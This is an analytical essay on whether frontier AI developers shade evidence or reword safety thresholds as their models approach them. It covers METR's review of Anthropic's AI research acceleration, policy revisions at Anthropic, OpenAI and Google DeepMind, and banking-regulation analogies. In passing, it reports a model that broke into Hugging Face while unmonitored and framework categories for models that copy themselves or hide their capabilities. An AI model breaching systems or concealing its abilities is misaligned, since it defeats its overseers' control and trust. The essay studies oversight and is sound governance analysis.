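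*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report as less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

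A score of 1.97 against a limit of 2 leaves a margin of 1.5 percent of the limit. A bank that needs a ratio of 10 percent to be well capitalized would have the same margin at 10.15 percent. Banks have to publish their ratios, so anyone can see how close they are to the threshold, whereas Anthropic told the public which side of the limit it was on but not how close it was.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

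METR had started work at Anthropic on 12 August, two days before the Risk Report came out. It worked there until 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training data, staffing and records of how Anthropic used its own models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work. METR published two documents on 5 November.

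In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold by that date. The two findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before models become dangerous.

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looks at the pace of progress itself. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

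The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4.

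METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

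Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than they should.

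Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much", and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish is also the Responsible Scaling Officer, so these doubts came from someone who helps judge whether the company has crossed the threshold.

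### From the filing to the pause

In the same week, Anthropic gave investors a different description, warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. The warning appeared in the document describing business risks that a US company must file before selling shares to the public. Three months earlier, the public had read only that the company had not yet met the threshold.

Investors can sue a company for leaving an important risk out of such a filing, but they can't easily sue it for mentioning one that never materialises, so a company near a line has reason to emphasise how close it is. Some investors may have liked the news, since it suggested that Anthropic's products would improve quickly. The filing is good evidence that the people running Anthropic took the prospect of a crossing seriously, but a company making a safety finding has the opposite incentive, to play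 down how close it is.

Cotra wrote on 6 November that, from her reading of METR's assessment and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) that the acceleration did not surprise him. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September system card for Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in a later one for its Haiku model. He was surprised that so many people, including METR's own staff, had expected less. He regretted the redactions, especially of METR's analysis of what might slow progress down, and wanted Congress to demand the full version, but he praised Anthropic for allowing the study at all.

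Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and its finding this time was that it had met the threshold.

The finding didn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything, but the company slowed down three weeks later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legal limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI and announced voluntary steps by Anthropic. The company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports two further steps. Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require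 a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's voluntary wait is much shorter than the one he proposes.

These steps were a far heavier burden than anything the threshold required, and Amodei calls them voluntary. They show that Anthropic was willing to accept a burden after a crossing, but not how it would have judged the evidence in August if a crossing had automatically brought a six-week delay. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it illustrates that *C* in the toy model can be negative.

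Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, and version 3.4 was still the current policy, so the company had not changed the definition after crossing the threshold.

### Which earlier pace to compare with

Most of the dispute is about which baseline rate of progress "twice" refers to. METR's baseline was March 2024 to October 2025. The footnote in version 2.2 used the average rate for 2018 to 2024, while version 3.4 uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much. Unless progress was perfectly steady, the fastest sustained rate is higher than the average over the same years, so the newer baseline makes the threshold harder to cross.

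A small change in the baseline would change the finding. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of short posts on the forum LessWrong, AECI scores on METR's graph have recently risen by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15.3 points a year, and Anthropic fell about 1.5 points short of the 30.5 needed to double it. If the earlier rate was 14.5 points a year, Anthropic had already doubled it. For comparison, the graph also shows pairs of models that dprkay takes to be different versions of the same underlying model, and their scores differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points.

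It also matters whose pace is measured. nostalgebraist (2024), in a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's assessment, points out that this wasn't the first doubling. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025. Each company doubled its pace once, at different times, and the industry as a whole didn't double twice.

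By that account, Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as it had before, but only slightly faster than OpenAI had since 2024. Anthropic was therefore at the threshold if only its own history counts, but far below it if OpenAI's pace in late 2024 counts as a sustained rate from before AI was contributing much. Brinsa likewise notes that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it was.

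Any measure of pace also lags. Suppose the rate of progress doubled on 1 October 2025 and stayed there. At the end of June 2026, the previous twelve months would include three months at the old rate and nine at the new one, an average of 1.75 times the old rate. The average wouldn't reach 2 until the end of September. Anthropic could therefore have written "not yet" in August in good faith if it relied on a backward-looking measure. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, and an estimate climbing towards 2 is a good reason to expect a doubling.

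### What the index measures

Nobody knows whether going from 140 to 150 on the index is as large an advance as going from 150 to 160, and METR's estimate depends on what it assumes about how task difficulty is spread along the scale. Changing that assumption produces much of the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't account for this uncertainty or for uncertainty about which models belong in the comparison.

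METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, when it counts all developers, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its recent rise is only catching up. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the wider comparison understates its progress. The first explanation supports Anthropic's August finding, and the second supports Cotra.

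The estimate also depends on whether it includes models that Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument hard to defend. However, a jump at Mythos followed by a faster pace still fits quite well. When dprkay redrew the graph with a jump there, the pace after it was 1.63 times the pace before.

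This gives an AI developer an advantage that a bank lacks, because a bank can't leave its newest loans out of its accounts. Outsiders can include an internal model only if the developer tells them about it.

### How much of it is due to AI

Version 3.4 also requires the doubling to be plausibly attributable to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, calculate that METR's estimates imply AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. One way to get this figure is to multiply the speed-ups. If overall progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80 percent of the effect, AI's part is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Adding the speed-ups instead gives 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.

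If AI has to account for a full doubling by itself, both figures are too low, because total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast by the adding method or about 2.4 times as fast by the multiplying method. If AI only has to be a plausible main cause of an overall doubling, 80 percent is surely enough. Cotra's summary of the policy and the word "plausibly" both fit the second interpretation better.

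Nostalgebraist doubts the 80 percent figure. If OpenAI doubled its pace in 2024 by introducing reasoning models, before AI agents were much use to researchers, Anthropic may have done the same a year later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI contributed a lot to the change in late 2025, but it claims that AI is now the main thing keeping the pace up. That is possible, because the easiest gains from a new training method run out and something else has to replace them. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing this, so outsiders cannot test Nostalgebraist's alternative explanation against the main evidence.

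The figures compare as follows.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's private central estimate, August | Just under 2 |
| METR's calculation from one of Anthropic's leading indicators | 1.97 |
| METR's estimate from AECI, October | 1.9 |
| The same with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's pace after a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| Lifland and colleagues' estimate of the part due to AI | About 1.7 |
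| METR's overall judgement | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

No central estimate in the table is clearly above 2. Cotra's conclusion depends on treating "about twice" as twice, which is reasonable for a figure this uncertain. But the August finding was also defensible given the numbers. Anthropic's November finding was more cautious than the public index required.

### Who has to prove what

With evidence like this, the finding depends heavily on how much certainty the policy requires. Suppose METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes all the uncertainty, and the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 1.9. A rough calculation, using a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then gives about a 40 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. The threshold would not count as crossed if the test were whether a crossing is more likely than not, but it would if Anthropic had to rule a crossing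 out.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to answer the second question, and doubt counted as a crossing. In August, Anthropic privately thought it plausible that it had already crossed the threshold, so it could hardly have ruled out a crossing. Under version 3.4, Anthropic itself determines whether it has crossed. The change in the burden of proof therefore probably mattered more to the August finding than the choice of index or baseline.

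The newer rule has some justification. If a developer had to treat every unresolved doubt as a crossing, it would declare crossings constantly once its tests stopped working, and the label would lose its meaning. But if the threshold counts as crossed only when the developer is convinced, the developer has no reason to settle the question quickly, and it also controls the evidence that would convince it.

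### Shading or honest disagreement

The main evidence of shading is the difference between the two versions of the August report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below the threshold, and it admitted in writing that it might be over, but it told the public "not yet". Its reason for redacting METR's evidence, that rivals could learn from it, doesn't apply well to the missing sentence. A competitor would learn almost nothing useful from "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", but a company might leave it out because of how it would look.

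The timing adds to the suspicion. When Anthropic reworded the threshold, a week before the 15 July date of the models METR reviewed, its own estimate must already have been close to 2. The company then reported a crossing only after an outside evaluator had published its doubts. Peek and Rosengren's data show a somewhat similar pattern among New England banks, many of which fell below the capital line only after examiners had visited.

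Yet Anthropic's conduct around the study suggests that it was not trying to hide the answer. When it published the August report, it knew METR was already at work, and it gave METR the private version that revealed the discrepancy. The week METR published, Anthropic warned investors that a crossing was imminent. It also had little to gain from staying below the threshold, because its policy no longer required it to stop. A crossing could still have been awkward, since the company was about to sell shares while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

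METR's team, which didn't share Anthropic's incentives, wasn't unanimous either, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of how much of the speed-up came from AI. Independent evaluators with eleven weeks of access couldn't settle on a figure, so Anthropic's could be slightly off without the company having skewed it.

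The most plausible account is that the August finding was an honest close call with a defensible number, and that Anthropic described it favourably by showing the public less of the doubt. That is milder than what the banks did with their loan losses, but it would still have misled anyone who took "not yet" to mean that the threshold was some way off.

Anthropic's internal records could change that judgement. Drafts and comments would show whether someone cut the sentence about exceeding 2 to protect a secret or to improve the message. Estimates dated June and July would show how fast the company believed it was progressing when it chose the new baseline. If the people who drafted version 3.4 knew that Anthropic would cross the threshold under one baseline but not another, their reasons for choosing would matter a great deal.

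This question will be easier to settle in hindsight than the one about biological weapons, because models' scores provide a record of progress. By the middle of 2027, anyone with scores from the newer models should be able to estimate how fast Anthropic was progressing in July 2026. An estimate of 1.6 would mean that Anthropic was right in August and perhaps overcautious in November. If the estimate is 2.5, the August finding was wrong by a wide margin, and there would have to be some explanation for Anthropic's belief that its figure was more likely too high than too low.

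## Whether developers move the thresholds as models approach them

Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold twice in the seven months before declaring that it had crossed the threshold. Developers have also changed other thresholds and the safeguards required for crossing them, sometimes within days of releasing a model. The most important of these changes loosened the rules, though several others tightened them. It is harder to show that a change altered a finding about a particular model.

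### Moving the line instead of the evidence

A developer whose model tests just over a threshold can try to avoid the consequence by interpreting the results generously or by redefining the threshold so that the same results fall short. If it redefines the threshold, its finding that the model falls below it will be accurate, and an auditor who checks that finding against the current policy will see nothing wrong. Only someone who controls the rule can redefine the threshold. IndyMac couldn't change the 10 percent line, although regulators had lowered capital requirements for the whole thrift industry in the 1980s.

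The toy model suggests that rewriting a threshold becomes more tempting as AI models improve. With *C* = 18 and *k* = 4, a developer that shades gaps of 1, 2 and 3 for three successive models loses 2, 8 and 18, or 28 in total. Suppose that the criticism and lost trust from rewriting the threshold once amount to a loss of 15. The developer loses less by shading for either of the first two models alone, but less by rewriting across all three. Shading a fourth model with a gap of 4 would mean a loss of 32, which is more than *C*, so a developer that could only shade would accept the consequence. A rewrite can cover that model too. The toy model's one reassuring result, that developers far over a threshold don't dodge it, therefore doesn't hold when they set the threshold themselves.

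A developer can also leave the threshold where it is and reduce the requirements that crossing it triggers. This lowers *C*, and the developer can then honestly declare a crossing.

The table lists the main changes since the start of 2025, apart from those to the AI research threshold.

| Date | Developer | Change | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Drops a promise to define the next level's tests early; adds a weapons threshold | Mixed | 52 days before Claude Opus 4 |
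| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops persuasion and the two lowest risk levels; adds a clause about rivals | Mostly looser | 1 day before o3 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrows its security standard | Looser | 8 days before Opus 4 |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Stricter | |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Turns its most demanding safeguards into recommendations; adds Risk Reports | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure | 14 days after a finding on Opus 4.6 |
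| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic | Gives its oversight trust power over outside reviews | Stricter | Between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | Rewords CB-2 | Probably looser | 14 days before Mythos 5 |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Announces a rewrite and compulsory monitoring | Stricter on monitoring | While the Astra finding was pending |

### Before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", in order to set each threshold before any model got near it. The company dropped that promise in March 2025. It said in its changelog that capability thresholds don't come grouped in neat levels, so the promise added needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

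Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the missing promise when Opus 4 came out in May. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company later pointed out that it did have capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to ASL-4. Anthropic ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4 without having published any of these tests. The finding may well have been right, but outsiders had no previously published criteria to check it against.

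The May change concerned ASL-3, the security standard that Opus 4 was about to need. The only insiders the standard had not covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an analysis of the October 2024 version, Anthropic had otherwise promised controls "to mitigate most insider risk". From 14 May, the standard no longer covered any sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state.

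Anthropic argued that its main worry about biological risk was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably bypasses a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that only a few employees could steal the model. This is a reasonable argument about how likely a theft is, but a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded copy.

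The amendment changed what ASL-3 required, but it didn't affect the finding about what Opus 4 could do, because Anthropic applied ASL-3 anyway. It made a difference to the launch only if Anthropic couldn't have met the earlier standard by 22 May. In that case, without the amendment, Anthropic would have had to delay the model or break its policy. Anthropic hasn't published an assessment against the earlier wording, which would show whether it could have met that standard in time.

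### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this with a list of what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In the current version, Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

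Williams and Freund found that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. But protection against theft by state-backed hackers, which the old policy required at higher levels, is now only recommended.

The old commitment always had an exception, which grew over time. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its rules, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it extended the exception to cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It promised that if it loosened its rules for this reason, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund describe the old policy as starting from strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if rivals didn't match them. They describe the new one as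 starting from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic said openly that it chose to "restructure the RSP before we reach these higher levels". It had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found that kind of change harder to notice, so the company deserves some credit for rejecting it.

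The rewrite did, though, abolish one threshold that a model was already close to, the lower AI research threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded, with some difficulty, that Opus 4.6 fell below it. The rewrite also removed the threshold's requirement to write a case about the risks of misaligned models. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage reports for future frontier models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, so less was lost in practice than the change of text suggests.

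The rewrite also reduced what a later finding required of Anthropic. When the company declared in November 2026 that it had crossed the successor to the higher research threshold, the security that version 2.2 would have required was only recommended. In February, no finding on the higher threshold depended on the rewrite, but the crossing came less than nine months later, and a company that expects rapid progress can foresee a crossing that far ahead.

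Williams and Freund also noticed that the new version omitted cyber operations, which the old one had listed as a capability to investigate, without explanation. The company evidently didn't ignore the danger, since it restricted Mythos Preview that spring.

### The second biological threshold

In version 3.3, Anthropic reworded CB-2, the threshold for help with new kinds of weapon, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. Its only explanation in the changelog was that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

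CB-2's predecessor, which Anthropic added in March 2025, covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. CB-2 now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists. The tests differ because a model that halves a weapons team's work helps it a lot, but the team may still need to recruit the specialist.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 despite thinking that, without safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That would be hard to defend under a threshold about substantial help, but it is consistent with one about replacing specialists. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2025 threshold concerned state programmes and Anthropic had reorganised its chemical and biological thresholds in version 3.0. Still, this change is the most likely of those in the table to have altered a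 pending finding.

There is a good argument for the new wording. Many tools, including search engines, give experts significant help, so a model may cross a threshold based on help long before it makes a new kind of attack possible. Anthropic also had little to gain by avoiding CB-2. But it could remove most of the doubt by publishing how Mythos 5 would have fared under the wording in force on 25 May.

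Anthropic tightened some of its procedures in 2026 and loosened others. In April it let its oversight trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewer. In July it required itself to disclose every redaction in the public version, as it had already done in its previous report. But it also stopped promising the fully unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, and promised it to at least 200 employees instead. It also allowed a report to describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, and the August report used the full 30 days.

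### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. The April 2025 version kept only high and critical. It also stopped tracking persuasion, where recent models had already reached medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would address persuasion through its terms of service and misuse monitoring.

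OpenAI probably could have released o3 without removing the low and medium levels the day before. Although the change looks like removing a threshold as models approached it, a medium score hadn't prevented a release, and no model was known to be at the level that would have. The change did remove a public record of how models were progressing, because a model that would once have moved from low to medium now stays below High.

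The same update added categories for models that might copy themselves or hide what they can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new framework's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it said the safeguards were too loosely specified for the framework to be "much of a commitment".

Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now release "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing any above medium risk. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

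OpenAI said it might release even a critical-risk model if another developer had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company, among other conditions, to first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements.

A clause like this ties a developer's safeguards to those of its least careful competitor. Suppose three companies each promise strong safeguards unless a rival releases a similar model without them. If one releases such a model, the other two may follow without breaking their policies. The clause has a sound purpose, since holding back a model may prevent little harm when everyone can already get a similar one elsewhere. But it also gives companies an incentive to conclude that a rival's model is similar and poorly safeguarded. OpenAI didn't rely on the clause for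 Astra, which it released with stronger protections.

Google DeepMind's framework has a milder version, under which the company's adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Adding a threshold can't exempt a model that is close to an existing threshold, so this change gives no reason to suspect evasion.

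In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework while its finding on Astra was pending. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite because models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023. OpenAI could have tried to avoid the existing threshold by waiting to judge Astra under the new text, but it applied the existing definition and found that Astra met it.

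OpenAI also made some safeguards stricter immediately. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes new monitoring that checks every token a model processes and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed, and OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on all its most capable models. The model that broke into Hugging Face had been running without such monitoring, so OpenAI was partly correcting a failure. Even so, it took on the extra computing expense at a time when a looser rule would have helped the company.

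### Correction or evasion

Companies argue that they wrote the early rules before anyone knew what dangerous abilities would look like. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were mostly chat programs. Under that policy, a model that reached a certain level of ability to operate and copy itself without human help would trigger stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the trigger into a checkpoint that called for more testing. It explained that it had chosen the original level partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more, and that it no longer thought such abilities required ASL-3 safeguards. On this argument, keeping the old rule would have directed security effort at the wrong danger.

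*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* at first criticised that year's policy as too vague to bind the company. Its author later changed position, accepting that promises of specific safeguards could waste resources because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter most, but added that a strong version of the flexible approach requires outside auditing.

Critics answer that a commitment is useful only if it holds when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Otherwise, outsiders learn what the company intends today but little about what it will do under pressure. A safety researcher at a leading AI company told Obsolete in 2024 that voluntary rules work until competition takes over as AI nears human level. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic's rewrite will encourage the 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks to weaken their own promises.

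Both sides can be right about different changes. Timing can help distinguish threshold gaming from legitimate corrections, but it has become less informative as releases have become more frequent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 came out about 87 days apart, so an amendment on a random day between them would have had about a 9 percent chance of falling in the last eight days. By 2026 Anthropic was releasing a new model about once a month, so a random amendment had nearly an even chance of falling within two weeks before a release. The CB-2 rewording is therefore less suspicious on timing alone than the 2025 security change. Legitimate corrections can also come just before a release, because staff are most likely to find flaws in a standard when they have to certify that a real model meets it.

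Advance notice lets outsiders object before a change affects a model. In October 2024 Anthropic promised to publish any new version of its policy "before any changes take effect". The July 2026 version requires publication only "prior to or on" the effective date, so the public may get no warning. Anthropic keeps its old versions online, many with the changes marked, which makes it easier to hold the company accountable afterwards.

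Even with the documents available, readers can misjudge what changed. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* originally accused the company of quietly downgrading a threshold for autonomous abilities to a mere warning sign. It withdrew the accusation after another reader compared the texts and concluded that Anthropic had never technically done so, although the company's test was either a poor warning sign or used tasks that were too easy. The original policy had set the threshold at a success rate above 50 percent on "the tasks" without making clear which tasks it meant.

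Approval from an outsider with nothing to gain from the next launch would be stronger evidence that a threshold change is a correction. When Obsolete asked what a changeable commitment is worth, an Anthropic spokesperson pointed to the board's approval of each revision. The board consults the company's oversight trust, but the trust has no veto over the text. Obsolete also reported that the trust was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website still listed only four directors in total in May 2025. The powers the trust gained in April 2026 cover reviews of Risk Reports, not changes to thresholds.

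The most useful test of a revised threshold is to judge the pending model under both the old wording and the new. If the results match, the revision didn't change the outcome, whatever its timing. If they differ, the company has to explain why the new result is better, and readers can judge that specific disagreement. This needn't delay a revision or force anyone to keep a bad rule, and a company that has already tested the model would usually only have to add a page or two to its system card.

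Anthropic introduced a list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, in version 3.0. It says it will try not to make these goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them", but it has made no similar promise about its capability thresholds.

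## Whether graded steps, safety margins or outside judges reduce the pressure

How much a firm distorts the evidence about a threshold depends on how much it would lose by crossing the threshold and how easily it can distort the evidence. A rule-maker can reduce the loss at any one point by splitting it into steps. It can make the evidence harder to distort by watching several signals or bringing in an outside judge. It can also expect some distortion and act early enough to allow for it. US banking offers evidence on each of these remedies, including one that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has been recommending since 1991 without success.

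### Splitting the cliff into steps

In the toy model, *k* is 4 and a firm loses 18 by crossing a single cliff, so it closes gaps of up to 3. If nine steps with a loss of 2 each replace the cliff, spaced more than one unit apart, the firm compares a loss of 2 at each step with the 2*g*² needed to avoid it, so it closes gaps of only up to 1.

Replacing a single threshold with nine smaller steps removes the largest distortions, but it gives firms nine places to shade their results instead of one. Suppose firms are spread evenly, one per unit of distance. At the single threshold, three firms shade by an average of 1.5 units, for a total of 4.5. With nine steps, one firm shades at each step by an average of half a unit, so the total is still 4.5.

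A smooth slope doesn't lower the total either. If the 18 builds up gradually over 18 units of distance, a firm saves 1 for every unit it shifts. Each further bit of shifting costs more than the last, and beyond a quarter of a unit it costs more than it saves. About 18 firms therefore shift by a quarter of a unit each, so the total is again 4.5. In this model the total is always *C*/*k*, however the rule-maker divides *C*.

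| Rule | Firms that shade | Largest shift | Total shading | Consequences avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cliff of 18 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 54 |
| Nine steps of 2 | 9 | 1 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Slope over 18 units | About 18 | 0.25 | 4.5 | About 4.5 |

The last column shows the best argument for steps. Under the cliff, three firms each escape a consequence worth 18, which might be a whole set of safeguards, while under the ladder, nine firms each escape a step worth 2. The ladder distorts the evidence as much as the cliff does, but firms avoid far fewer safeguards in total.

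Steps work better still if shading has a fixed cost. Even when the gap is tiny, somebody has to write the strained memo and persuade a colleague to sign it. Suppose this adds 2 to the cost that grows with the gap. On the ladder, shading now costs 2 + 2*g*² to save 2, so it stops. At the single cliff, it continues for gaps up to about 2.8, where 2 + 2*g*² reaches 18. Small steps and internal scrutiny therefore reinforce each other, and a rule-maker who can't make even small favourable readings inconvenient will gain less from a ladder.

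Banks' five capital categories were already graded steps, and they had little visible effect on the insurance fund's losses. Many banks declined too fast for the early steps to matter. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), which reviewed how Prompt Corrective Action performed in the crisis, shows that of the 270 failed banks that went through the process, 69 entered it in the second-lowest category and 39 in the lowest. In the lowest category, the 90-day deadline for closing a bank leaves no time for gradual pressure.

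Capital falls late, but that doesn't fully explain this, because examiners' overall ratings, which also cover management, earnings and access to cash, skipped steps too. GAO found that 65 percent of 292 failed banks had skipped a rating of 3 in a single quarter, typically going from a fairly healthy 2 to a troubled 4. Either the banks collapsed that quickly or examiners put off the first downgrade until they had to make two at once.

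Graded steps would suit AI models that each improve a little on the last, as Anthropic's recent ones seem to have done in biology. They would help less with a model that is several steps above its predecessor. Developers could reduce that risk by testing during training rather than just before release, so that they detect some of the intermediate steps.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies currently have few graded steps. OpenAI removed its two lowest levels in 2025. Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add thresholds with lighter safeguards before its AI research threshold, but version 3.4 of its policy doesn't add any. Safeguards are easier to divide into steps than they look. Even a pause can come in steps, such as Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait and the longer one that Amodei wants the law to require.

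More steps also mean more requirements to write in advance, and some will turn out to be wrong. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he was glad to drop requirements he felt "were distorting our safety efforts". He has a point, but an unnecessary step worth 2 wastes much less effort than an unnecessary cliff worth 18.

### Acting before the danger

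A safety margin is a gap between the level at which people act and the level they think is dangerous. It can make up for shading. If firms use shading to avoid a single trigger until they are 3 units past it, a rule-maker who thinks 100 is dangerous can set the trigger at 97, and every firm at 100 or above will accept the consequence.

If a model scores between 97 and 100, a firm that reports the score honestly loses 18, while one that understates it loses little. The honest firm takes this loss even though the rule-maker's own estimate is that its model isn't yet dangerous. In effect, the safety margin penalizes honest firms because other firms understate their scores.

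A safety margin also lets a company whose model scores 98 say truthfully that nobody thinks the model is dangerous and that the trigger is only a precaution. If that makes a favourable reading easier to defend, *k* falls. With *k* = 1, firms close gaps of up to 6, so a trigger at 97 really operates at 103. The early trigger has then become a new cliff, and firms have used up the safety that the margin was meant to add.

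Banks may have treated a safety margin as another threshold. The 10 percent line for "well capitalized" banks works as a margin because it is two points above the line at which compulsory restrictions start, but Orozco and Rubio found banks clustering there. The newer buffer on top of the 8 percent minimum is better designed, because the limits on dividends tighten in stages as a bank uses up the buffer.

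Regulators could widen the banks' safety margin by raising all the cutoffs. GAO surveyed 29 researchers, regulators and people from the industry. Of these, 17 thought this would make the rule more effective, and four thought it would make it less effective. Critics said higher cutoffs would catch more healthy banks, and that some banks might make up for lost lending with riskier investments. Higher cutoffs also wouldn't help with problems that don't show up in a bank's capital measures. GAO points out that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had strong capital measures in 2022, and both failed in March 2023.

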